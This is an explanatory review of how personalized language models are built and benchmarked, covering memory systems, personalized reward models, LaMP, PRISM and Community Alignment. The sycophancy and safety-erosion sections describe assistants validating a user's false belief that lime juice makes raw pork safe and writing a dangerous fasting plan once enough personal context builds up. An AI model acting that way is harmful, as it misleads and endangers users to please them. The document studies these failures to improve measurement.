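# Benchmarks for personalized language models and what they fail to measure

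## How assistants are personalized and how a benchmark scores the result

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. In recent years, the companies behind these assistants have added features that carry over information about each user, so two people who type the same question can get different answers. Personalization means using information about a user to change a model's answers for that user. Researchers have built many benchmarks, tests with fixed materials and scoring, to measure how well it works. Most of them score fit, which is how closely an answer matches what a given user wrote, chose, rated highly or said they wanted. An answer that fits closely can still harm the user, for instance by confirming a mistake.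 How well a test can detect such harm depends a good deal on where its evidence comes from.

### One question on its way through memory

Suppose a user mentions in March that she likes Thai food, and in May asks her assistant what to have for lunch. (OpenAI's ChatGPT help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives this example without the months.) For the March remark to affect the May answer, software has to extract it from the old chat, store it, and supply it to the model when she asks about lunch. Memory is the information that an assistant keeps from earlier conversations and supplies to the model in later ones.

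A language model often does the extraction, following written instructions. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reprints the instructions for a memory system called Mem0. They require entries that make sense on their own and include the person's name, dates, plans and emotional reactions. They also restrict the model to the user's own messages, excluding the assistant's replies.

A memory file can hold attitudes and self-descriptions as well as tastes in food, and an assistant can flatter any of these. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. In 96% of cases, they found no explicit request to remember anything, though they searched for words such as "remember" and "save" and would have missed requests worded differently. GPT-4o labeled 52% of the entries as containing psychological information.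 One recorded that the user fears failure, particularly over career decisions.

Most systems store all this as plain text. ChatGPT at first kept a list of separate items. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new system in which a background process reads many chats and keeps updating its description of the user. For example, it changes a planned trip to Singapore to a past one after the date passes. Anthropic's Claude now saves short topic files during the chat. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude leaves out health, religious beliefs, politics and similar subjects unless the user turns them on.

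When the lunch question arrives, the simplest design pastes the whole store into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of the harms that stored memories can cause, write this as

$$p = [M \parallel q]$$

where $M$ is the set of stored statements about the user, $q$ is the new question, the two bars mean joining one text to the other, and $p$ is what the model gets. The alternative is retrieval: software searches the store and inserts only the entries that bear on the question. Claude can search past chats in this way as a separate step, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, only when past context is likely to improve the answer. *M2A* (2026) prints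 the instructions for an assistant that runs the whole thing as a loop. The model decides whether to search, writes its answer, then decides whether the exchange held anything worth keeping.

So the user gets a suggestion of green curry instead of a sandwich. The model itself has not changed, because everything personal is in the prompt. This makes it easy to remove the memory, put the same question to the same model, and compare the answers. Such a paired comparison is the most direct way to see how the user information affected the answer. It is harder to run on a commercial product from outside, since OpenAI warns that the sources listed under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it. Pulipaka and colleagues generate the memories and assemble the prompt themselves, which gives them control but makes the test somewhat less realistic.

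### Training on one person's preferences

A developer can also personalize by training. The usual tool is a reward model, a model trained to predict which answer people, or one person, would prefer. It learns from pairs: one prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer somebody chose. The reward model $r$ gives each answer a number. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses, the chance that a person prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ is

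$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts $r$ until the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible, and the developer then trains the assistant towards answers that score well.

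A single reward model for everybody doesn't distinguish between people who want different things. Training a separate one for each person is difficult because each user supplies only a few comparisons, and a model trained on so few will learn noise as well as the user's preferences. *One Adapts to Any* trains a shared starting model that can be adapted to each user with a small number of comparisons. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) keeps one reward model and gives it a short description of the user, so that answers full of statistics score higher for someone who likes statistics. Another approach puts the user's past comparisons into the reward model's prompt, but *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models fail to pick up the preferences those comparisons express. The paper instead encodes each user's preferences in a separate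 set of weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for using both methods, prompts for the immediate context and training for stable tastes, because a prompt has limited room and changes the surface of an answer more easily than the reasoning under it. A tester looking for harm can read and delete a preference stored as text, but needs the model from before the training to see the effect of preferences trained into the weights.

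### What a benchmark consists of

A personalization benchmark needs inputs (information about a user and a new question), a target that counts as right for that user, and a metric that scores the model's answer against the target.

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, a fairly typical benchmark. Its inputs are invented chat histories for 100 invented users, each followed by a question, such as what to eat. The target is a preference that the history reveals, either outright or only through a complaint or a rhetorical question. RealPref scores multiple-choice and true-or-false questions by accuracy. For free answers it uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge gives marks from 1 to 5 for whether the answer shows awareness of the preference, respects it in its content, and is useful.

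Models scored well above chance on multiple-choice questions, but closer to chance when the same options appeared one at a time as true-or-false questions. Guo and colleagues suspect that models had been picking the odd one out among the options, which requires no knowledge of the user.

A benchmark can score a model against text the user wrote, answers the user rated, or preferences the user stated. LaMP uses the first, asking a model to reproduce things like a person's own headlines. PRISM, a dataset in which people scored live replies from several models, provides the second. When the user is invented, the stated preferences are ones the designers put into the user's history. These targets do not always agree. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) found only weak correlations between what participants had told a survey they valued and what they credited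 in the answers they rated highest, though they note that the design of the task may be partly responsible. A model could therefore score well against a person's ratings but badly against the same person's stated preferences.

Whichever target a benchmark uses, the correct answer is defined by the user's own taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) takes this furthest. It pairs answers of the same general quality and counts the one that better fits the user's needs as correct. This is a sensible way to measure fit, but the score doesn't show whether the assistant should have resisted what the user wanted.

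OpenAI's published tests of ChatGPT's memory have a similar scope. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's own figures for 2026 as 82.8% for recalling facts about the user, up from 67.9% the year before; 71.3% for following preferences, up from 55.3%; and 75.1% for keeping up with the passage of time, up from 52.2%. None of these tests covers agreement with a mistaken user. Anthropic says it applies safeguards and runs evaluations on memory to keep users safe, but gives no results.

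### Sycophancy, belief reinforcement and safety erosion

In the lunch example, the memory file might also record that the user prefers short, cheerful answers and wrongly believes that lime juice makes raw pork safe to eat. A short, cheerful reply is fit. Recommending a raw pork salad and assuring her that the lime will kill the germs is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating a user where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The assistant can correct her about the pork and still keep the reply short and cheerful.

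This definition follows Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, who stress that a model should affirm valid claims and respect genuine preferences. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Politeness, warmth and empathy are not sycophantic by themselves, but an answer with no factual errors can be if the model has given up its independent judgment to please the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives a clear example using 18 − 12, where agreeing with a user who says 6 is genuine agreement and agreeing with one who says 5 is sycophantic.

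Few conversations are that clear-cut, and researchers still disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes inflated praise for a user's work from agreement with a user's position. It also cites a study in which experts were fairly consistent in recognizing unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagreed about many other behaviors.

An LLM judge that only counts agreement will penalize a model for agreeing with people who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore have their judge first label the user's claim (valid, refuted, contested, a matter of faith and so on) and then classify the response, from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response fails when it does not challenge a claim that warrants correction. The judge matched the majority label of three of the paper's authors on 275 of 299 examples, about 92%. Small details in the judge's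 instructions can also change the score. The grading prompt in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) allows a polite opening if the model then corrects the user. But in borderline cases between "sycophancy" and "neither", the judge must choose "sycophancy" if the answer validates the false premise at all. A laboratory that used the opposite tie-break could report a lower sycophancy rate for the same model.

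Belief reinforcement is an increase in a user's confidence in a belief, caused by the assistant's answers and not warranted by evidence. For example, the user might have been 60% sure about the lime juice before a week of friendly chats and 90% sure afterwards, only because the assistant kept agreeing. Transcripts alone cannot establish this. Researchers have to ask her how sure she is before and after the chats, and compare her with people who had different chats or none. A sycophancy rate describes the assistant's answers and does not measure belief reinforcement, since the user might ignore the flattery.

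Safety erosion is a model's increasing tendency to give harmful answers as personal context accumulates. For example, a model might refuse a new user's request to plan a week-long fast without water, but write the plan when the same request comes from a user whose memory file contains three months of enthusiastic fasting diaries.

### Three meanings of "long"

The literature uses "long" to describe a long prompt, a conversation of many turns, and repeated use over weeks. This makes the term awkward for discussing belief reinforcement and safety erosion, which can both take time to develop.

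A long prompt gives the model a great deal of text at once, followed by a question. Its length is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. RealPref's histories run from about 2,000 to 247,000 tokens, and the longest include inserted chats that have nothing to do with the user. The histories in *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) span six simulated months and average about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens. Language models wrote these histories in advance, and the model under test receives all six months at once, before a multiple-choice question. The researchers also surveyed 160 real people over 13 weeks to decide how often their simulated users should change their minds, but that survey tracked preferences around life events, not the effects of talking to an assistant.

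In a live multi-turn conversation, the model reads its own earlier replies before writing the next one. If it concedes a point in the third turn, the concession and the user's response to it are both in the text it reads for the fourth, so one agreement can lead to another. Over weeks of use, things also change between conversations. The memory system revises its file, and the company may update the model. The user may act on the advice, reconsider it, or hear a friend disagree with it.

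Most benchmarks described as "long-horizon" or "long-term" test how well a system uses a long prompt. LongMemEval, which much of this literature cites, gives a system a chat history and then asks for facts from it (*Beyond Recall*, 2026). *UTILMEM* (2026) observes that existing memory benchmarks mainly check single facts against fixed answers, and *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) observes that later ones have mostly made the conversations longer. *DynamicMem* (2026) replaces the chats with months of activity across several apps, but the system must still work out the user's state from a record. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) points to newer tests in which an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, has to use what it learned in earlier sessions. These tests are closer to real use, but according to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), most evaluations still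 rely on short, closed tasks or on synthetic users, who have no beliefs for an assistant to reinforce.

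## Benchmarks that compare output with what a user wrote

*LaMP* (Language Model Personalization; Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) uses text that real people wrote for their own purposes, such as headlines, emails and tweets, rather than simulated users or conversations. It gives a model part of each person's archive and tests how closely the model can match a part it has not seen. This takes few resources and doesn't require guessing what people might have written. But it only measures imitation, and recent checks suggest that much of the score has little to do with the individual.

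### Seven tasks

In the headline task, the input is a news article, the target is the headline its author gave it, and the user profile is a list of the author's earlier articles with their headlines, averaging more than 200 articles. The other six tasks also have an input, a target and a user profile. The scores below are for FlanT5-base, a small model that Salemi and colleagues trained on each task, with and without relevant items from the user's profile in the prompt.

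| Task | What the model must produce | Source | Metric | No history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Which of two papers the user cited | Research papers | Accuracy | 0.518 | 0.734 |
| Movie tagging | The tag the user chose, out of 15 | MovieLens | Accuracy | 0.468 | 0.556 |
| Product rating | The stars the user gave, from 1 to 5 | Amazon reviews | Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.275 | 0.246 |
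| News headline | The author's headline | Huffington Post | ROUGE-1 | 0.153 | 0.186 |
| Scholarly title | The author's title for an abstract | Research papers | ROUGE-1 | 0.418 | 0.450 |
| Email subject | The sender's subject line | A private email collection | ROUGE-1 | 0.379 | 0.587 |
| Tweet paraphrase | The tweet as the user worded it | Twitter | ROUGE-1 | 0.509 | 0.528 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the target. It can be misleadingly high when one label is very common, so movie tagging also uses F1. For each tag, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's uses of the tag that were right) with recall (the share of movies with that tag that the model found). If the scorer averages F1 over the tags, a model that ignores the rare ones scores lower. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, so predicting four stars for a five-star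 review is an error of 1. Root mean squared error gives large errors more weight.

LaMP splits its data in two ways. The split by user puts different people in the training and test sets, which simulates an assistant with a new user. The split by time puts the same people in both sets, with their latest items used for testing and their older ones as the profile. This simulates an assistant with an existing user, but it also lets a model learn a person's habits during training.

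LaMP remains a standard test in 2026. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared a new method of selecting history with eight existing ones on six LaMP tasks. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (Wang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) used the same six tasks with LaMP's default metrics, and left out the email task because its data is not public. That is unfortunate, because Salemi and colleagues included the private emails so that models could not have seen the answers. The other tasks mostly use text from the public web, and a model trained on a Huffington Post headline might reproduce it without having learned anything about its author.

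Papers that use LaMP usually report a gain over a model without the user's history. Salemi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 23.5% for models trained on the tasks and 12.2% for models used without further training. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) reports a gain of 15.3% for its best method.

### Scoring text by shared words

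ROUGE-1 counts the words that a model's text shares with the reference, which in LaMP is what the person actually wrote. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference. Recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the model's text. The usual score combines them:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a journalist's headline was "Senate rejects the new budget", and a model writes "Senate approves the new budget". Four of the model's five words (Senate, the, new, budget) are in the journalist's headline, so precision is 4/5. Four of the journalist's five words are in the model's headline, so recall is also 4/5, and the score is 0.8.

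Another model writes "Lawmakers vote down budget plan". Only "budget" matches. Precision and recall are both 1/5, and the score is 0.2.

So the false headline scores four times as high as the true one. ROUGE-L, the other text metric in LaMP, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. It also gives the false headline 0.8 and the true one 0.2. Word overlap does not measure truth, and changing a single verb can reverse the meaning of a sentence while removing only one match.

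A model that knew the journalist well might still score better on average, since it would guess more of her words. But she could have been happy with many headlines, and the score rewards closeness to the one she published. Salemi and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They note that the common metrics for generated text, including those that compare meanings, don't account for the user, and they call for new ones.

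The difficulty grows with the length of the text. *LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extended the format to four longer kinds of writing: emails, abstracts of research papers, product reviews and Reddit posts. The reviews are roughly thirty times as long as LaMP's headlines. To write a review, the model receives the product description, the user's rating, a summary of the user's experience and other reviews by the same person. LongLaMP also splits its data by user and by time, but the Reddit posts had no dates, so Kumar and colleagues assigned them random ones.

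History helped most with emails. The ROUGE-1 score of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.177 to 0.349 on new users' emails, perhaps because people reuse greetings and signatures that a model can copy. The gains elsewhere were smaller, and the metrics sometimes moved in opposite directions. When GPT-3.5 wrote Reddit posts with history, ROUGE-1 rose from 0.277 to 0.290 while ROUGE-L fell from 0.140 to 0.137. METEOR, which also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, rose from 0.153 to 0.208. Kumar and colleagues concede that these metrics do not fully capture long writing or personalization, but defend them as a common way to compare models.

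### The wrong-user control

Adding history can raise a model's score without giving it information about the user. On the email task in Salemi and colleagues' test, FlanT5-base scored 0.379 without history, 0.473 with one random email from anybody's archive, and 0.486 with one random email from the user's own archive. Most of the improvement from 0.379 to 0.486 therefore came from seeing any email with its subject line. The score reached 0.586 only when software picked a relevant email by the same user.

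The wrong-user control is meant to separate the two effects. It replaces a user's history with another user's and measures how far the score falls. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, examined whether it does separate them. They used a task in which the model assigns a news article to one of 15 categories, which was LaMP-2 before movie tagging replaced it. They left the weights of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, unchanged and trained an add-on that compresses six items from a user's history into eight vectors (lists of numbers) and feeds them to the model. They trained the add-on three times from different random starting points and tested it on 1,605 articles from 323 users.

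| History supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.794 |
| Other people's articles, matched to the user's by category and similarity | 0.784 |
| None, in training or in testing | 0.771 |
| The user's own, category labels only | 0.767 |
| A similar user's | 0.758 |
| None in testing, after training with history | 0.745 |
| A random user's | 0.692 |
| A random user's, category labels only | 0.680 |

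A model given the user's own history scores only 2.3 points higher than a model trained without any history. The ordinary wrong-user control, which compares the user's own history with a random user's, shows a difference of 10.1 points. It exaggerates how much the model uses what it knows about the individual, because the other 7.9 points are the damage that a misleading history does. All differences here are calculated from the unrounded scores.

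For example, if an article is about a parliamentary budget debate, a user's history full of politics nudges the model towards "politics". A random user's history might be about football and recipes and nudge it towards something else. The score drops because that history is about the wrong subject, and the history of almost anyone else who reads or writes about politics would have prevented most of the drop.

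Several other results support this explanation. When Romanova and colleagues deleted the articles and left only six category labels, the difference between the right and the wrong user's history was still 8.7 points, or 86% of the original. When they built a false history from other people's articles, each in the same category as the one it replaced, the user's real history was ahead by only 0.9 points. One of their two statistical methods narrowly rules out a lead of zero, and the other does not rule it out. The benefit of having a history also came almost entirely from articles whose category already appeared in it. The model did more than count labels, though. Choosing the most common category in each user's history gives an accuracy of only 0.436, which is worse than giving the same answer for everybody (0.476).

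The measured gain from history also depends on the baseline. If a model is trained with user histories and the baseline removes them only at test time, the gain appears to be 4.8 points, about twice the real figure, because a model trained this way does badly without a history.

All 323 test users also appeared in the full training data, which LaMP's split by time allows. Romanova and colleagues therefore divided the users into two groups, trained on one group at a time, and tested on both. For users the model had trained on, using their own history scored 3.2 points higher than using a similar user's. For new users the difference was 0.65 points, with an uncertainty range from −1.1 to 2.2, so there may be no advantage. Yet replacing a new user's history with a random user's, which is the ordinary control, lowered the score by 7.9 points. That control alone would have suggested that the model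 personalized well for new users.

One possible reason for the difference is that the model learns in training which categories each user mostly goes with, and then uses the history merely to recognize the user. In one experiment, Romanova and colleagues trained the model with every user permanently paired with a similar user's history. It scored 0.789, almost as well as with the right histories. When it was then given the users' own histories, its score fell to 0.761. This fits the explanation, although the model could also have learned from the content of the borrowed histories.

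On four other LaMP tasks, the swap made almost no difference. Accuracy on citations was 0.671 with the user's own history, 0.670 with a random user's and 0.676 with no history. Scholarly titles scored 0.501 with either person's history. Headlines and product ratings were slightly better with the user's own history, but by no more than the variation between training runs. In a small trial with new users on the current movie-tagging task, the score was 0.500 with the user's own history, 0.501 with a similar user's, 0.496 with a random user's and 0.451 with no history.

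Those tasks may still contain something personal. Salemi and colleagues got a large gain on citations by searching each user's archive for papers relevant to the question, whereas Romanova and colleagues used six fixed items and compressed them into eight vectors. They say the task, the metric, the training or the compression could explain the missing effect. They also cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which relevant items from other people's archives improved results on two LaMP tasks but worsened them on four.

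Liu and colleagues found a small personal effect with a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B. On a combined quality index for six LaMP tasks, set at 100 with the user's own records, the model scored 99.1 with records from other users on similar subjects and 98.0 with the whole profile swapped. They also measured how much the history raised the probability that the model assigned to the user's actual text. That gain fell from 0.041 per token to 0.024 with the substituted records and 0.005 with the swapped profile. The user's own records therefore added something beyond their subject matter, at least by this more sensitive measure.

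The audit examines only one abandoned task in depth. Its models are small (3 billion parameters, with a check at 0.5 billion) and keep their own weights fixed, and the histories are short, at six articles. The matched histories control for subject but do not separate writing style from preferences, and the results for new users do not rule out a modest benefit. The order of the four main conditions stayed the same when Romanova and colleagues gave the model the histories as plain text, which suggests that compression did not cause the pattern. The safest conclusion is that a drop after a random swap is weak evidence of personalization unless researchers also test histories on the same subject, a model trained without history, and users who were not in the training data. The same caution applies to benchmarks with simulated users such as PersonaMem.

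### Measuring style

If subject matter is the problem, a benchmark could measure how a person writes, regardless of topic. Sawant (2026) tested three such measures in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*. He had Qwen 3 32B write posts from neutral summaries of real posts by 50 bloggers from an archive. For each of five summaries per blogger, the model wrote once without personal information and once with each of three personalization methods, giving 1,000 texts.

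The first metric was LUAR, a model trained on Reddit posts to recognize whether texts have the same author. The second was an LLM judge that listed five traits of each blogger's style and checked how many appeared in the new text. The third compared the frequencies of 60 common function words, such as "the" and "of", which authorship researchers have long used to tell writers apart.

The metrics barely agreed, with correlations of 0.013, 0.026 and 0.067 across the 1,000 texts (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The judge's scores were clearly highest for the method in which a language model first writes a description of the blogger's style and then writes from it. The judge detected 54% of the traits in those texts, compared with 38% in texts written without personalization. LUAR scores were almost the same for all the methods.

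There are good reasons to distrust the judge here. It found only 43% of the traits in the bloggers' own writing, a smaller share than it found in the imitations. Sawant attributes this to the method and the judge both relying on a language model to pick out the features of a person's style, so the method produces the features that the judge checks for. The judge also produced two lists with little in common when it listed the same blogger's traits twice.

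LUAR has the advantage that its scores for generated text can be compared with its scores for real posts. Real posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and posts by different bloggers averaged 0.626. The model's texts scored between 0.484 and 0.508, so they were less similar to the target blogger's posts than another blogger's posts were. Sawant calls this the authorship gap.

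LUAR may simply have been detecting machine-written text. Sawant replies that LUAR could also identify which blogger each generated text imitated, so it must have measured more than machine authorship. That is a fair reply, but the machine's own style could still account for most of the gap. The correlations may be low partly because they compare individual texts, and LUAR is much less reliable on one post than on five. The study covers only English blogs and prompting methods, and it uses a single generator apart from a smaller repeat with a second model. It includes no human readers and does not test ROUGE. Liu and colleagues did use human raters, on headlines and tweets. Their method won about 60% of comparisons for consistency with the user's style, with moderate agreement among the raters.

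Sawant also found that the wording of the task can make unpersonalized text seem like the blogger's own. When the prompt contained the first sentence of the real post instead of a neutral summary, the judge attributed 50% of the unpersonalized texts to the blogger, up from 22%, even though the model had no other information about the person.

### Writing as the user

With these precautions, archived writing can show whether a model picks up someone's vocabulary, phrasing and usual choices, which is useful for a tool that drafts emails. The writing tasks don't test for sycophancy, which occurs when an assistant answers the user, because in them the model writes as the user.

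Suppose a customer gave a magnetic bracelet five stars and wrote that it had cured her arthritis. In LongLaMP's review task, the model would receive her rating and a summary of her experience, and its output would be compared with her original review. The highest-scoring answer would repeat the claim that the bracelet cured her. If her review was 40 words long, and the model reproduced it exactly but added a ten-word warning that used none of the same words, precision would drop from 1 to 0.8 and the ROUGE-1 score from 1 to 0.89. Repeating the claim isn't necessarily sycophantic, since a ghostwriter is supposed to express the client's opinion. To test for sycophancy, someone would have to ask the model, on her behalf, whether the bracelet works, and LongLaMP contains no such question. The classification tasks have the same limitation, because the correct star rating is whatever the customer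 gave, even if it was unfair to the product.

These benchmarks can't measure belief reinforcement because the people whose writing is in the archive never read the model's output. They also don't test safety erosion, since the tasks ask for text such as titles, tags and reviews, not for help with anything dangerous. If a model did refuse to write something, ROUGE would score the refusal like any other text with few matching words.

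Liu and colleagues use "harm" in a different sense, to mean cases in which a user's history led to a worse result than no history at all. They report that harm rose from 23.2% to 31.7% when they supplied ten past records instead of five.

Training a model to score higher on LaMP could also make it more sycophantic, and the LaMP score would not reflect that change. Splitting the data by time doesn't help detect long-term harm either. It puts a person's emails in date order, but the later emails stay the same whatever the model wrote in earlier tests.

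## Datasets of people's own ratings: PRISM and Community Alignment

In PRISM and Community Alignment, unlike in LaMP, people read several answers to the same message and judge which they like best. Their judgments are direct evidence of what individuals want from an assistant, but much weaker evidence of what is good for them, because they judge each answer just after reading it and nobody checks whether they were right.

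### Six conversations with 21 models

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in November and December 2023. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Two groups of 300 roughly matched the populations of the UK and the US by age, gender and ethnicity. The full sample still leans white, Western and educated.

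Participants started with a survey in which they gave their background and said how often they used language models. They then wrote instructions for how an AI should behave and a short description of their own values. They also used sliders to rate how much they cared about particular qualities in a model. Most people wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, and these qualities averaged 86 to 89 out of 100. Participants disagreed far more about whether a model should reflect their own values, which averaged 54.

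The conversations came next, two of each of three types:

- **Unguided:** the participant could talk about anything.
- **Values-guided:** the topic had to be important to the participant or represent their values, such as work, religion or family.
- **Controversy-guided:** the topic had to be something that people in the participant's community, culture or country disagree about.

Controversy-guided conversations were more often about abortion, gender or the Israel–Palestine conflict, while unguided ones were more often about recipes, travel or popular culture.

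In each conversation, the participant typed an opening message and got answers from up to four models from a pool of 21. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that earlier scores would not influence later ones. The conversation then continued with only the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at every turn for the participant to rate. Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words, partly so that length would not determine the ratings.

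The result is 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated answers. Each rating carries a pseudonymous ID that links it to the participant's survey.

Participants differed in which answers they preferred even when they sent nearly identical messages. One cluster of such messages, "Does God exist?", came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared alongside three others.

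### Turning ratings into a test

To make a benchmark from PRISM, researchers pair up the answers to each message and have a reward model predict which one the participant rated higher. Four answers to one message give six pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces a pair from a participant who asked who the president of South Africa was. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer. A reward model gets this pair right if it scores GPT-4's answer higher. If the participant had preferred the wrong answer, the reward model would have needed to score that one higher instead.

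PersonalRewardBench, which is partly made from PRISM, extracts all its pairs this way. According to *P-GenRM* (2026), which uses it, the benchmark leaves out pairs with a quality difference of less than 10%. This removes some noisy judgments but also makes the test easier than predicting people's choices in general.

PRISM is popular for this work because few datasets record who rated what. *PEARL* (2026) calls it the only public dataset with persistent user IDs, information about each user, numerical ratings and several answers per message. Some researchers also use the survey profiles separately from the ratings. In the follow-up study *PRISM-X*, for example, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the profiles to GPT-4o and had it play the participants.

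### Community Alignment

Participants can only choose among the replies they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who each tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One wants a reply that draws on faith, and the other wants a secular one. If all the replies are secular, the dataset will not capture this difference.

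Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between answers written to express different values. They then had 21 models answer the same prompts. Nearly all of the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

They also tested whether a model could learn a particular set of values from PRISM's answers. GPT-4o picked whichever answer better expressed a given set, such as traditional values. Models trained on these picks barely moved towards the values and beat their original versions little more often than chance. The researchers then replaced PRISM's answers with ones from a single model, which they had asked for four responses representing diverse values. Models trained on those won around 70–90% of the comparisons. GPT-4o both picked the answers and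 judged the results, so the exact figures depend on how it interpreted each value, but this was true in both conditions.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. Annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose the best of four answers. In the first turn, a model writes three of the answers together so that they differ, and the fourth is an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama. The annotators write some of the opening prompts and all of the later messages, while the other opening prompts are set in advance. They also explain their choice in 44% of comparisons.

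| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People judging the same prompt | 1 | At least 10, for 2,582 prompts |
| Form of judgment | Score for each answer | Choice of one answer |

Having many people judge answers to the same prompt lets researchers separate differences in taste from differences in what people ask about, which are mostly mixed together in PRISM. But choosing an answer doesn't show how strongly someone preferred it, while PRISM's slider does.

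### Predicting one person's choices

A model can predict PRISM choices moderately well without any information about the person. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on the pooled choices of 1,113 participants and tested it on 278 others. The model got 64.0% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for random guessing. A personalized reward model is only useful if it does better than a pooled model like this one.

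Training a separate reward model for each user doesn't seem to be enough. *EXACT* (2026) used such models as one of its baselines, and on PRISM they averaged between 49.6% and 58.9%, depending on the underlying language model. Its test pairs differed from those in *PEBS*, so the comparison is loose.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split the reward into a shared part and a personal part so that each could be studied separately:

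$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the list of numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$. $V$ contains a few directions in which answers can differ. The weights $\bar{w}$ show how much people in general care about each direction, and $\delta_u$ is the adjustment for user $u$. Setting $\delta_u$ to zero for every user leaves a model of shared taste, and comparing the full model with this one shows what the personal adjustments contribute.

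The personal part contributed nothing measurable. The shared part alone predicted 63.3% of choices on PRISM and 70.5% on Community Alignment, compared with 59.0% and 63.6% for the existing reward model. On Community Alignment, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Eldagla and colleagues also ran a wrong-user control, and on both datasets a user's own preferences predicted that user's choices no better than a random other user's preferences did. Even for the 37 annotators who had at least 250 pairs each, the personal part brought no gain. For new users, a personal adjustment learned from five pairs made predictions 1.2 points worse.

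To test whether the method could detect personal preferences at all, Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, with two groups of users wanting opposite things. Accuracy rose from about 54% to 83%, so the method can find a strong and simple preference with the amount of data PRISM has per person. It might still miss weak or complicated ones, and it matched only about half of the artificial users to their own preferences. The study also relied on a single existing reward model to represent the answers. But a lack of variety in the answers is unlikely to explain the Community Alignment result, since Zhang and colleagues designed that dataset to fix this problem.

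Some of the earlier, more impressive results came from a bug. The public code for LoRe, a well-known method for personalized reward models, formatted the preferred answers as normal text but the rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the preferred answer by its lack of brackets. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

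Other studies find a benefit. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) generates a description of a person from their past choices. In tests on PRISM and one other dataset, adding the description improved LLM judges significantly but reward models only slightly. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) describes the evidence on personalized methods as mixed.

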